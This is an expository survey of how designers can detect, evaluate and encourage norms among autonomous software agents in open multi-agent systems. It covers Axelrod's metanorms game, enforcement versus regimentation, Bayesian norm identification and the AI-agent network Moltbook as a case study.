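# Governing norms in open agent systems without the power to impose them

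## What are norms, and what makes a system of agents open?

A multi-agent system is a computing environment shared by many programs, called agents, that each choose their own actions in pursuit of goals, usually on behalf of a person or an organisation. Examples of agents include software that buys and sells in an online marketplace and household devices that exchange data to run a home. If one company writes every agent in the system, it can write good behaviour into their code. In an open system, agents from different makers can join and leave while the system runs, so nobody can write good behaviour into all of them.

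The designer of an open system builds or runs it but doesn't build or own the agents in it. Designers still want the agents to behave in certain ways, such as paying for what they order or offering resources to a network as well as taking them. Standards like these are norms. Computer scientists have studied norms among software agents since at least the early 1990s, borrowing from sociology, law and game theory. Much of that work bears on how a designer can help a norm take hold without being able to program the agents or decree how they behave.

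*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary website where agents with many different owners publish posts, including invitations to tender, prices and comments. The site's designer wants no abusive comments and no images that infringe copyright, since either can bring a fine or a lawsuit. The paper uses this example to work out who would check the posts. Moltbook, a social network on which every participant is an AI agent, has since come close to this imaginary site. It carried 1.3 million posts by about 120,000 agents in 40 days at the start of 2026 (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, *Form Without Function*, 2026).

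### Conventions, norms and laws

In some groups people greet each other by shaking hands, in others by bowing or kissing on the cheek. Any of these works if both people do the same thing. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), the standard account of such habits still comes from the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. On that account, a convention is a regularity of behaviour that solves a coordination problem, a situation in which people gain by matching each other and can do so in more than one way. Conventions are therefore arbitrary in the sense that the group could have settled on something else.

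A convention, such as greeting people with a handshake, carries no obligation, and someone who bows instead suffers only an awkward moment. *Engineering the emergence of norms*, a research survey by Haynes, Luck and colleagues (2017), defines a norm as something that imposes an obligation and exposes anyone caught breaking it to the risk of punishment. For a social norm, the punishment comes from other members of the group. Army officers once considered themselves bound to fight a duel when someone insulted their honour, and an officer who declined could expect his fellows to think less of him.

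Laws are norms that a group has written down and given officials to administer, such as the law against assault. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart saw three defects in a society that has only social norms. Members disagree about what the norms require, nobody can change them deliberately, and punishment is haphazard. His remedy was a set of rules about rules, which settle what counts as law, how the law may change, and who judges violations. These rules don't make a law stronger than a norm. Many officers fought duels when duelling was illegal, because a norm required it. A rule that a designer puts in the terms of service is something like a law, and the agents' habits may conflict with it.

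The boundaries are fuzzy, as Haynes and colleagues admit. Suppose most agents on the posting site happen to quote prices in euros, which is a convention. It becomes a social norm if they begin refusing to trade with agents that quote in dollars, even though the pricing habit is the same.

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod defined norms in a way that avoids having to say exactly when the change happens. By his definition, a norm exists to the extent that members of a group usually behave in a certain way and are often punished when others see them behave differently. Both the behaviour and the punishment are matters of frequency, so a norm can be weak or strong, and it can grow or decay, which is what Axelrod wanted to study in simulations. An observer can also measure both without knowing how the agents work internally. If 95 in 100 posts on a site are clean but nobody ever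 reacts to the other five, the norm against bad posts is weak because the punishment is missing.

Researchers who simulate norms usually consider a norm established once a set share of the population stably complies with it. Most set that share at 90%, though one group has required 100%. Norms can form and spread long before that point, and an established norm can still collapse when circumstances change.

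### Openness, heterogeneity and autonomy

In *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, Artikis, Sergot and Pitt call a system open if it has three features. First, the agents' internal architecture is not public, so the designer can judge them only by their behaviour. Second, the agents do not necessarily share any notion of the common good, so some will break rules to get what they want and others will break them by accident. Third, nobody can predict how the agents will interact, so rules written before launch will miss some cases.

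Other researchers emphasize change over time. *PLATO* (2026), a paper on agents that learn in open systems, lists three forms: agents come and go, tasks appear and disappear, and the agents themselves change in goals, preferences or abilities. The first causes the most obvious problems for norms. A newcomer may not know what the others expect. An agent facing a fine can leave and, as Alechina and colleagues point out, rejoin under a different identity. Changes inside an agent are harder to notice. An owner can replace the software behind an account overnight, and the designer can then learn little from the account's record of good conduct.

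Heterogeneous agents differ in goals, abilities and internal workings. A designer who cannot see inside the agents has to assume that they differ, even though they may not, and so cannot rely on any single means of influence to work on all of them. For example, closing an account is a serious loss to an agent that has spent months building up customers, but matters little to one that opened its account this morning to post abuse.

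The word "autonomy" can mislead because it covers two separate powers, the power to break a norm and the power to choose which norms to accept. Haynes and colleagues call the second norm adoption autonomy. An agent can have the first without the second. They describe a proposed home network for a person with Parkinson's disease, in which a norm obliges the television remote-control app to enlarge its buttons during a tremor. The app might fail to comply in some circumstances, but it cannot influence what the norm is. The human contributors to an open-source software project have both powers. They can ignore the expectation that their code should compile, and they can also agree among themselves to expect something different.

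If agents can break norms but not choose them, the designer's task is to get them to comply with a known list. Agents that can also choose their norms may develop standards that compete with the designer's. Designers should presume that agents from many owners on a posting site can do both.

### Making violations impossible, or making them costly

The simplest approach, where designers can manage it, is to make violations technically impossible. Researchers call this regimentation, a term from Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot's 1993 work. In an automated auction, an example from Artikis and colleagues, the software can block a bid made out of turn, or the auction house can redefine a valid bid so that the untimely one has no effect. Enforcement, by contrast, leaves violations possible and uses sanctions, which can be rewards for keeping the norm as well as penalties for breaking it.

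Regimentation works only on actions that the system itself controls. A bank can program its ledger so that no account goes below zero, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues give this example in *Regulated MAS* (multi-agent systems), and note that no marketplace can physically prevent a seller from failing to ship the goods. They add that a constraint no agent could violate would be more like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy, than a norm.

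*Governing Governance* (2017) notes that regimentation also requires either a physical barrier or access to the agent's program, and a designer who does not own the agents lacks that access. Monitoring every agent costs money, and a system with many agents may not have the resources to check each action before it takes effect.

Even a designer who could regiment everything might not want to, because rules have exceptions. For example, a driver rushing to an emergency has a good reason to exceed the speed limit, and a car that physically could not do so would be less useful in that situation. Haynes and colleagues worry more generally that rigid control makes a system less useful. People build open systems partly so that agents can solve problems the designer did not foresee, perhaps with abilities nobody had imagined when the system was new, and rigid control prevents some of this.

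*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) distinguishes enforcement by a single authority, by a subset of agents with powers to police the rest, and by agents that hold themselves to the norm. Who can enforce a norm depends on the system. Peers in a file-sharing network can refuse to share with a cheat, unless anonymous access prevents them from identifying the cheat. In a private marketplace, the peers may have no means of punishing anyone, but the operator can bar the offender.

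### Why some norms are easier to keep than others

The enforcement a norm needs depends on what agents gain by breaking it. Game theory makes this precise with the idea of an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

For example, two agents on the posting site want to trade, and each must quote prices in euros or dollars. If they choose the same currency, each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise, they don't trade and each gets 0. The first number in each cell is agent A's payoff, and the second is agent B's.

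| | B quotes euros | B quotes dollars |
|---|---|---|
| **A quotes euros** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A quotes dollars** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both agents quoting euros is an equilibrium, and so is both quoting dollars, because an agent that switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. Now suppose an agent meets partners at random from a large population, and a share *p* of them quote in euros. Quoting euros then earns *p* on average and quoting dollars earns 1 − *p*, so euros are the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. It is hard to get a majority to settle on euros, but once even a bare majority has, the rest gain by switching and no one has to punish them.

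The prisoner's dilemma is different. Suppose two agents on a site compete for readers, and each can either check its images for copyright before publishing, which is slow, or publish them unchecked. If both check, the site keeps its good reputation and each gets a payoff of 3. If neither checks, the site's reputation suffers and each gets 1. If only one checks, the other publishes first, takes the readers and gets 5, while the one that checked gets 0.

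| | B checks | B does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A does not check** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Agent A gets more by not checking, both when B checks (5 rather than 3) and when B does not (1 rather than 0). The same holds for B, so the only equilibrium is that neither checks and both get 1, although both would prefer that they both check and get 3 each.

A norm of checking therefore needs support from outside the game. Suppose an agent that skips the check faces a penalty. When the other agent checks, skipping gains 2 points, so the expected penalty has to be more than 2. If the designer catches only one violation in ten, the penalty has to exceed 20, and an agent that can leave and come back under a new name may escape it. Repeated meetings can help, because an agent that expects to deal with the same partner again has a reason to follow the norm. But that requires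 agents to recognise each other, which an open system does not guarantee.

The norm against infringing images is of this second type whenever an agent gains by breaking it. So is the norm against abuse, at least for agents whose owners want attention. Telling agents about either norm probably won't be enough to make them follow it, though it could be enough for a norm about which currency to use for prices.

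### What the designer of the posting site can see and do

The designer can see each post, when it appeared, and which account posted it, but not an agent's goals or whether two accounts belong to the same owner. Alechina and colleagues assume that agents sign their posts digitally, which lets the designer trace a bad post to an account but doesn't prevent it from being posted. They also assume that anyone who checks a post can tell objectively whether it breaks the norm, and can then produce evidence that others can verify almost instantly. This second assumption is generous, since people argue at length about what counts as abuse. Even if it holds, each check uses some resources, and the site may not have enough to check every post.

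The designer controls very little beyond the site. They can refuse or delete a post, limit how many an account may publish, charge a fee, close accounts, set conditions for entry and publish advice. They cannot rewrite an agent or collect a fine from one that has left.

Moltbook shows roughly how far such powers reach. On 8 February 2026 its operator limited new agents to three posts, 20 comments and one new community in their first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the average number of first-day actions fell from about 33 to about 4. A written instruction not to promote cryptocurrency in the main community was less effective. The daily number of such posts there dropped by 83%, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because overall posting had declined. Their share later rose to 53%, after the operator had loosened the rules on following other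 agents and introduced a puzzle for verifying posts. These figures compare the days before and after a change, with no control group and a large influx of newcomers in between, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the gap between the effects of the cap and the instruction is still clear.

Moltbook's operator can also influence agents in a way that most designers can't. Owners who connect an agent to the site normally set it to download a checklist from the operator every 30 minutes and carry it out. General encouragement in a reference document to upvote good posts had little visible effect. After the operator made upvoting a step in the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose, though only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

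Whether Moltbook has norms in Axelrod's sense is less clear. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents enforce community norms. Of 6.7 million comments, only 1,084 had received any downvotes. *MoltNet* (2026) reached a more positive conclusion by looking at what agents wrote. When machine-formatted posts from an automated protocol spread into communities meant for other things, agents in 30 of the affected communities discussed the posts, and in 21 of those at least one agent complained. Both findings can be true, but one complaint in a whole community is little evidence of a norm, and a complaint that has no consequences for the offender is a weak punishment.

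## Why has research assumed that norms come from peers or from a central authority?

The designer of the posting site falls between two research traditions, both of which began from other real problems. In one, somebody with power over the whole system writes the norms and enforces them. In the other, nobody has that power, and the agents have to regulate each other's behaviour. Haynes and colleagues describe two broad strands of work along these lines, one on designing norms for a known purpose and one on how norms arise and spread by themselves.

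### Norms from the centre

In 1995 Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz published a theory of how to write laws for artificial agents before switching them on. They called a law useful if, when all agents obey it, each can still carry out its tasks whatever else the others do. For robots that carry goods around a warehouse, a law that no robot may move prevents every collision but isn't useful, because nothing gets delivered. A law that robots keep to the right and give way at crossings is useful if it guarantees that each robot can get from any shelf to any loading bay.

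Haynes and colleagues think this test is both too strict and too lax. A law that gets robots through 99 times in 100 fails, while two laws that pass count as equally good even if one doubles the length of every trip. The bigger problem for an open system is the condition that everyone obeys. A warehouse owner can program every robot to obey, but one robot from another maker that cuts across the aisles removes the guarantee.

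Researchers in Barcelona began developing electronic institutions in the late 1990s, using a Spanish fish auction as their model. Anyone can send an agent to the auction, but the agents can't talk to each other directly. Each one communicates through a program called a governor, which passes on a message only if the rules allow that agent to send it at that point. For example, the governor blocks a bid made before the auctioneer opens the round. This regimentation doesn't rely on the agents to obey, but it works only on what passes through the governors. If one central program checks every message, it also becomes a bottleneck, and the whole market stops when it fails.

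In their survey *Norm emergence in multiagent systems*, Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2019) point out that when norms are fixed at design time, a change in circumstances may mean redesigning every agent. Some organisations can't stop work while that happens.

A central authority can instead leave violations possible and punish them, which can work very well. Haynes and colleagues give the example of seat belts in the United Kingdom. During the 1970s the government ran campaigns in which popular public figures explained the benefits, but no more than 40% of drivers wore a belt. In 1983 it introduced a fine, along with heavy advertising. Compliance was about 40% a month before the law took effect, 50% the day before and 95% the day after, and has stayed near that level since. But the government had traffic police to spot offenders, and drivers couldn't escape a fine by taking on a new identity.

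### Axelrod's norms game

The peer tradition started from a different question, which was how cooperation can emerge among egoists "without central authority". Axelrod (2006) recalled his long interest in this question in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, a short look back at his 1986 paper of the same name. His model deliberately leaves out a government, so any enforcement has to come from the players.

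The simulation has 20 agents, each with two traits. Boldness is an agent's readiness to break the norm, and vengefulness is its readiness to punish others for breaking it. Each trait takes one of eight values between 0 and 1, which the program initially assigns at random. On the posting site, breaking the norm might mean publishing an image without checking its copyright.

Each agent gets four opportunities to break the norm. For each one, the program draws a number *S* between 0 and 1, the chance that any given other agent will notice a violation. The agent knows *S* and breaks the norm if its boldness is higher than *S*. Every agent that notices then punishes the offender with a probability equal to its own vengefulness.

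| Event | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| An agent breaks the norm | +3 for that agent, −1 for each of the other 19 |
| Another agent notices and punishes it | −9 for the offender, −2 for the punisher |
| Metanorm version only: a third agent notices that someone let the offence pass, and punishes that | −9 for the agent that let it pass, −2 for the punisher |

After the four opportunities, the program creates a new generation. Agents that scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Random mutations slightly change the traits of some copies. The program keeps the population at 20, but Axelrod didn't explain how, a detail that turned out to matter.

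An agent that breaks the norm gains 3 points and the others lose 19 in total, so the group would be better off if nobody did it. At first, punishment is enough to discourage it. If *S* is 0.1 and everyone is fully vengeful, about two agents will notice, and the offender can expect to lose 17 points to punishment after gaining 3. Bold agents therefore leave few descendants, and average boldness falls.

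An agent loses 2 points each time it punishes, while everybody benefits from having fewer offenders. An agent that leaves the punishing to others gets the same protection without losing those points, so vengefulness falls as well. For a while this does no harm, because hardly any agents are bold enough to exploit it. Then a mutation produces a bold agent. It can use all four opportunities and gain 12 points while each of the others loses 4, and nobody punishes it, so its descendants take over.

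Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations each. Two runs ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, two with low values of both, and only one with high vengefulness and low boldness, the combination that amounts to a norm. With much faster computers, Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran the game 1,000 times for up to a million generations and found that the norm almost always collapsed. Axelrod had expected this, but his five runs were too few and too short to establish it.

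### How the metanorm helps, and why it stops helping

Axelrod's solution was a metanorm, a norm that obliges agents to punish offenders. An agent that sees an offence and doesn't punish it is also an offender. Each of the 18 remaining agents notices this with the same probability *S*, and punishes it with a probability equal to its vengefulness. If both probabilities are one half, letting the offence pass saves the agent 2 points but brings an average of four to five punishments, which take away about 40 points. Agents therefore do best when they are vengeful and not bold. The norm took hold in all five of Axelrod's runs.

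When Galan and Izquierdo ran this version for a million generations, however, the norm usually collapsed eventually. They argue that enforcement fails because it has worked so well. Breeding depends on how an agent scores compared with the others. An unpunished offence puts the offender 4 points ahead of everyone else. If all the others see it and punish it, the offender loses 171 points and they lose 2 each, which sets it back 169 points relative to them. When everyone is fully vengeful, an offence benefits the offender only if *S* is below 4/169, or about 2.4%, and boldness settles around that level.

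The only offences left are ones that almost nobody sees. When few agents can see an offence, few can see that somebody failed to punish it. With *S* at 1%, an agent that doesn't punish an offence saves 2 points and can expect to lose only 1.6, even if all the others are fully vengeful. Forgiving agents therefore start to do better. As they spread, agents that fail to punish become even less likely to be punished themselves, and eventually boldness returns.

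Galan and Izquierdo tested an odd implication of this reasoning, that a stronger temptation to break a norm can help sustain it. When they raised the reward for breaking the norm from 3 to 10 points, the norm held in almost all runs, because there were enough visible offences to keep punishment worthwhile. They also cut both the penalty for failing to punish and the points lost by imposing that penalty to a tenth, since people may grumble at someone who arrives late but rarely at the colleagues who didn't complain. The norm then collapsed quickly.

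How often the norm collapses depends on seemingly minor details of the simulation. In Galan and Izquierdo's version, it collapsed in nearly 70% of long runs. *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod’s Model* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2010) reports collapse in 13%, or 128 of 1,000 runs, after changing one breeding rule. Under the original rule, when nobody breaks the norm, every agent scores zero and so qualifies to leave two copies. The program then doubles the population and discards half at random, so vengefulness can fall by chance. In one example, it dropped from 0.71 to 0.55 in a single generation. Mahmoud's group had each agent leave one copy in this situation.

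The mutation rate also matters, though the norm's collapse did not become steadily more or less common as the rate fell. In the same group's later runs, the norm collapsed 13% of the time with a rate of 1%, 40% of the time with a rate of 0.1%, and never with a rate of 0.01%. These percentages can't forecast what a real system will do. The mechanism is more informative because it doesn't depend on the breeding rule. When there is almost nothing to punish, agents have little reason to keep up a habit of punishing that puts them at a disadvantage.

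### Replacing evolution with learning

A simulation that deletes weak agents and copies strong ones assumes that someone has complete control over the population, which is a strange assumption in a model of a society without authority. In *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) set out to remove this assumption and two others. They also wanted agents to keep their strategies private, and to punish another agent for failing to punish an offence only if they had seen that offence themselves.

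The first change was to let agents copy each other's traits instead of breeding. When everyone copied the best scorer, the norm formed but later collapsed, because the best scorer was often an agent that had escaped punishment. When each agent copied a random member of the above-average group, the norm held in every run for a million steps. But when agents also had to see the original offence, the norm collapsed in every run.

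Learning from experience finally worked. Each agent keeps separate tallies of what it has gained or lost by breaking the norm, lost by punishing, and lost by failing to punish. An agent with a below-average total adjusts its traits by one step out of seven. It becomes less bold if it has lost points by breaking the norm, and more vengeful if it has lost more by failing to punish than by punishing. Occasionally it tries random values instead. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the norm then held in all runs, even with the rule about seeing the offence. One odd agent can no longer do much damage, because the others shift only slightly in response and soon shift back.

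This is a real improvement on Axelrod's model, but it is of limited use to the site designer. Every agent has to run the same learning rule, and the designer can't install it in agents that belong to other people. The agents also need to know the average score. Agents in the model can't escape a 9-point punishment by leaving, but an agent on the site could. Later work has extended the peer approach but still leaves peers in charge. *Establishing Norms with Metanorms over Interaction Topologies* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) moved the game onto networks. More recent studies, such as *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024) and *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya and colleagues, 2025), examine punishment and metanorms among language models.

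### The gap that Haynes and colleagues described

In 2017, Haynes and colleagues reviewed methods for establishing norms and concluded that most research had concentrated on systems in which peers establish them. They presumed that this was because a centrally controlled system can often just decree a norm. This left out systems in which some control over norms is desirable but imposing them isn't possible. Their example was a system that is open to autonomous, heterogeneous agents and is meant to maintain particular community standards, which is a fair description of the posting site.

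Their own table of methods supports them. For each of its 20 entries, it lists who has to observe the agents' behaviour and whether the method assumes that agents lack norm adoption autonomy. The counts are as follows.

| Who or what the method observes | Entries | Entries that assume agents can't choose their norms |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's own dealings or its peers | 12 | 0 |
| Peers outside the agent's neighbourhood | 1 | 1 |
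| The whole system | 7 | 7 |

The site designer can see every post, and the agents on the site can choose their norms. No entry combines these two conditions, because all seven methods that use a view of the whole system assume that the agents have no say in the norms.

The table supports only limited conclusions, though. Haynes and colleagues picked a representative selection of methods, not a complete list. The 12 methods in the top row neither require agents to choose their norms nor specify where norms come from, so a designer could borrow some of them. A paper may also include assumptions that its method doesn't need. For instance, several of the seven entries are schemes for setting fines, and a well-chosen fine may also deter an agent that has its own norms, if the designer can collect it.

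### Was anything already in the gap?

Haynes and colleagues' statement is wrong if it means that nobody had worked on partial control. By the early 2000s, Tennenholtz, who helped found the theory of social laws, had also helped develop k-implementation, in which an outsider can't change the rules of a game but can promise the players payments. In 2011, Centeno and Billhardt published a method for regulating open systems with adaptive incentives. Silk, a design that recommends norms which agents may reject, appeared in 2016, as did Alechina and colleagues' scheme for paying agents in tokens to check each other's posts.

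Engineers of open computing grids, where people lend each other processing time, had described the designer's situation in nearly the same words. They couldn't alter the programs that other people brought to the grid, so they turned to indirect control. A central authority issued norms backed by sanctions and incentives, and revised them as conditions changed, while distributed observers looked for violations. In their tests, the grid became more robust and recovered quickly from attacks.

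Some methods in Haynes and colleagues' survey also belong here. Agents that never change their behaviour can pull a population towards a convention, and a designer could supply such agents. Alexander Artikis proposed letting agents rewrite the rules of a running system, but only if the rules stay within a set distance of the designer's preferred specification.

So methods were available, but they had mostly not been combined. A designer has to notice that a norm is forming, work out whether it's a good one, and then encourage or discourage it. Haynes and colleagues found only three frameworks that covered more than one of these steps. The most complete was a service that detects norms from the punishments agents hand out, and then recommends some of those norms. It rates a norm by how often the behaviour occurs, how likely agents are to punish violations, and how this changes over time. A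 designer can learn from these ratings how firmly a norm has taken hold, but not whether it does any good. If agents on the posting site began punishing anyone who reported abuse, the service might well recommend that newcomers not report it.

Haynes and colleagues also knew of no research in which the system works out what a norm is worth to everybody, tells the agents, and lets them decide whether to adopt it. Silk comes close, but this gap is narrower and easier to defend than the one they are usually thought to claim.

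Progress since then seems to have been slow. In 2019 Morris-Martin and colleagues still divided norms into those established top-down by an authority and those established bottom-up by the population, and they listed something close to engineered emergence as a topic for future research. They did suggest combining the two by basing a system's explicit rules on norms that agents develop among themselves. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* includes a middle case between one authority and self-restraint in its classification of enforcers, but this category falls well short of a tested method that a designer could follow from start to finish.

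### Do open systems need peer pressure or an authority?

Behind this assumption is an older disagreement about who should enforce norms. Some researchers argue that an open society of agents needs peer pressure if it has no rules or authority that everyone accepts, because nobody else can enforce anything. Others add that central policing takes too many resources. Morris-Martin and colleagues report this argument and its limits. Peer pressure can't convert the agents that break the norm if there are too few enforcers, and if there are too many, the society may use more resources on enforcement than it gains.

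The case for a central authority starts from the failures of peer enforcement. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that people set one up in response to collapses of norms like those in Axelrod's game. Citizens who don't want the burden of punishing offenders themselves can each pay a small levy for somebody else to do it, as Wild West towns pooled money to hire a gunfighter. The levy stays small only while offenders are few, so this arrangement suits a community where most people still follow the norm, and may be unaffordable once everyone is breaking it.

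Much of the disagreement comes from considering different kinds of system. In a file-sharing network with no owner, there may be no authority to appeal to. The posting site has an owner, who can state the norm in the terms of service and close an account that breaks it. The owner can't check every post, but the agents could help with that. Relying on them to punish violations too would be risky, judging by how rarely agents on Moltbook downvoted anything. For a site like this, the most promising arrangement is probably for an authority to declare the norm and apply the sanctions while peers do much of the monitoring.

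A designer in this position has several means of partial control. They can pay agents to keep a norm, or promise payments that are due only under certain conditions. They can add a few committed agents to the population or change which agents meet each other. They can recommend norms and publish non-binding rulings on disputes. They can reward agents for reporting violations and adjust punishments to the offender's record. They can also set entry conditions, such as a deposit or a trial period, and let agents or their owners help write the rules.

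## How can a designer tell which norms are forming, and whether they are good ones?

A designer has to know which norms the agents already have, and whether those norms do any good, before paying agents to keep a norm or barring those that break it. Haynes and colleagues treat detecting, evaluating and influencing norms as a cycle the designer has to repeat, because established norms can decay or outlive their usefulness, and new patterns of behaviour keep appearing.

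A designer may be able to detect a norm just by watching a sample of agents deal with each other. To evaluate the norm, the designer also has to see how those dealings turned out for everyone they affected, perhaps weeks later or off the site. To influence it, the designer has to see whether behaviour changed after each attempt and, if there are rewards or penalties, which agents changed theirs.

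The designer of the posting site has a complete log of posts and can use it to track totals, such as complaints per day. A jump in complaints shows that something has changed, but not which agents did what. A program can also search the log for a particular sequence of events, such as two agents answering an offer with the same counter-offer within a minute. A match identifies the agents responsible, but someone has to think of the sequence first.

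Most methods for finding unknown norms are designed to help an agent that has just joined a society stay out of trouble. Haynes and colleagues suggest that these methods should also work on norms that are still forming. A designer could run them on the log or through observer agents placed on the site.

### Working back from a punishment

A newcomer to a park who sees one person shout at another can guess that the second has just broken a norm. Savarimuthu and colleagues (2013) automated this kind of inference in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*. An agent records what others do and, whenever it sees a punishment, retrieves the last few events before the punishment (three in the main example). It then looks for actions, or sequences of actions, that precede a large enough share of all punishments.

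In one example, agents in a park can eat, litter or move, and the observer has seen ten punishments. Littering came shortly before all ten and moving before four, so with a threshold of 50% the observer keeps littering as a candidate and drops moving. But eating also came before all ten, presumably because agents eat before they have anything to throw away, so it becomes a candidate too.

The observer decides whether each candidate is a norm by asking a neighbour. In a simulation with 100 agents, four of which punished litterers, every agent had identified the norm against littering by round 7 when agents could ask anyone, and by round 91 when they could ask only a punisher. In an open system, the neighbour might lie. A designer with a full log can instead look for agents that ate without littering and check whether anyone punished them.

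The algorithm has too little evidence to detect norms when punishments are rare, as on Moltbook, where hardly any comments received a downvote. Punishments may be missing because everyone follows a norm or because nobody enforces it, but the algorithm treats both cases as the absence of a norm. In one of the simulated parks, the agents lost their knowledge of the park's norms within about 100 rounds after the last punisher left. They could have dropped the norms in the same way if everyone had stopped littering.

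Delay causes a different error. If the punishment comes a day after the offence, the last three events before it are innocent, and the observer blames those. A longer window would include the offence, but also many more innocent actions. The observer also has to recognise a punishment. Savarimuthu and colleagues assume that it can, which is reasonable for shouting, but on the posting site a punishment may be a sarcastic reply, or a refusal to trade that leaves no post.

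### Looking at what agents avoid

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes a method, first presented in 2013, that does not rely on punishments. An observer watches an agent, infers its goal, and lists the other ways it could have reached that goal. Anything that agents could do but never do is a possible prohibition, and anything they do every time is a possible obligation. If five roads lead from A to B and drivers use only four, a norm may forbid the fifth.

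Drivers may also avoid the fifth road because it is full of potholes. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that an observer will infer false norms when some options are harder to use than others. Too few observations have the same effect, since after three trips at least two of the five roads will be unused. A real prohibition can also lead the observer to infer a false one. If a norm forbids the only two streets that lead to a square, no law-abiding driver ever appears in the square, and the observer concludes that a norm forbids the square as well. This mistake is harmless to a driver who obeys the real norm anyway, but it could mislead a designer who wants to know what the agents object to.

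The basic version assumes that nobody breaks a norm, so it permanently removes a prohibition from the list if even one driver uses the forbidden road. An extended version counts the observations for and against each candidate norm and keeps those with a high enough ratio of for to against.

The bigger difficulty for the site designer is that the observer needs to know the possible ways of reaching a goal. For a driver, a map shows the possible routes. But the designer can't see what the agents on the site are trying to achieve, and an agent that writes free text can pursue a goal in more ways than anyone could list.

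### Weighing both kinds of evidence

Three years after that first version, Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), combined punishments and avoidance in one calculation. Each candidate norm has odds, which compare its probability with the probability that there are no norms at all. After each observation, the observer updates them:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the norm exists ÷ its probability if there are no norms)

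In their experiments, every norm starts with odds of 1 to 2. They assume that other agents notice 99% of violations and punish 99% of those they notice, and that at each step there is a 1% chance of a punishment unrelated to norms. Punishment therefore follows littering about 98% of the time if there is a norm against it, and 1% of the time if there isn't. One punished act of littering multiplies the odds of the norm by about 98, and one unpunished act divides them by about 50. This also deals with the confusion over eating, because each time an agent eats and nobody punishes it on the spot, the odds of a norm against eating fall by the same factor of 50.

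Avoidance changes the odds more slowly. Suppose the five roads are equally good and agents obey norms 99% of the time. If a norm forbids the fifth road, an agent has just under a 25% chance of taking any particular one of the other four, compared with 20% if there is no norm. Each trip on one of those four multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 1.25, and ten trips multiply them by about nine. A single trip on the fifth road divides them by 100.

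Cranefield and colleagues compared the three methods on a random network of 35 locations. After watching 20 trips, an agent used the norms it had inferred to choose its own routes. Precision is the share of its chosen routes that complied with the actual norms, and recall is the share of all compliant routes that it recognised as acceptable. The figures are averages over 50 repetitions.

| Method | Precision, 1% violations | Recall, 1% violations | Precision, 30% violations | Recall, 30% violations |
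|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian odds | 65% | 96% | 67% | 85% |
| Events before punishments | 45% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Avoided routes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gap is probably smaller in reality. Cranefield and colleagues wrote all the norms in their own method's format, and their simulated agents chose routes exactly according to the method's assumptions. They attribute the other two methods' poor results to inferring too many norms, which rules out nearly everything. With 1% violations, this explanation fits the avoidance method, which inferred 27 norms to the Bayesian method's 18, but not the punishment method, which inferred only eight.

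The Bayesian method's precision was also unimpressive, at 63% after one trip and 65% after 20, so a newcomer relying on it would still break a norm on about a third of its trips. That precision could be enough for a designer who only wants a shortlist of candidate norms to investigate.

The 99% settings would be badly wrong on a site like Moltbook, where they would make the first few unpunished violations almost rule out any norm. More realistic settings make the evidence weaker. If agents punished 1% of the violations they noticed, a punishment would only double the odds that a norm exists, because it would be about as likely to be random as deserved. The method also assumes that punishment is immediate, so delayed punishment remains a problem.

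Agents that write in ordinary language can also provide evidence of a norm by stating it outright or complaining when someone breaks it. The complaints that *MoltNet* counted are evidence of this kind. In a 2010 simulation that Haynes and colleagues describe, agents gave more weight to a possible norm each time they received a message such as "you must do X". The researchers assumed that the agents could recognise such messages, which is much more plausible with language models. But an agent that writes "you must" has only proposed a norm, so the designer still has to check whether others comply and whether anyone punishes those who don't.

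### Does the norm do any good?

A program called IRON scores norms while a system is running. Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues tested it on a simulated road junction in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (2013). After each collision, IRON proposes a norm that might have prevented it, announces the norm to the cars, and monitors what happens when they keep or break it. It later drops norms that score low on either effectiveness, the share of compliances that ended well, or necessity, the share of violations that ended badly.

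Both measures require the designer to see compliance as well as violations, which isn't always possible. In *Using IRON to Build Frictionless On-line Communities*, Morales, Mendizabal and colleagues applied the program to a simulated posting site. They couldn't measure how effective a ban on spam was, because an agent that refrains from posting spam looks the same as one that never intended to post any.

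For example, a designer can see whether agents follow the norm that invitations to tender should state a closing date. An invitation ends badly if it leads to a dispute. The designer looks up 20 invitations in the log.

| | Ended well | Ended badly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Norm kept (date stated)** | 8 | 2 | effectiveness = 8/10 = 0.8 |
| **Norm broken (no date)** | 8 | 2 | necessity = 2/10 = 0.2 |

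The norm has an effectiveness of 0.8, but there is no sign that it prevents disputes, because two invitations in ten led to one whether or not they had a date. When agents keep a norm, the share of bad outcomes is 1 minus its effectiveness, and when they break it, the share equals its necessity. Keeping the norm therefore goes with fewer bad outcomes only if the two scores add up to more than 1, and here they add up to exactly 1.

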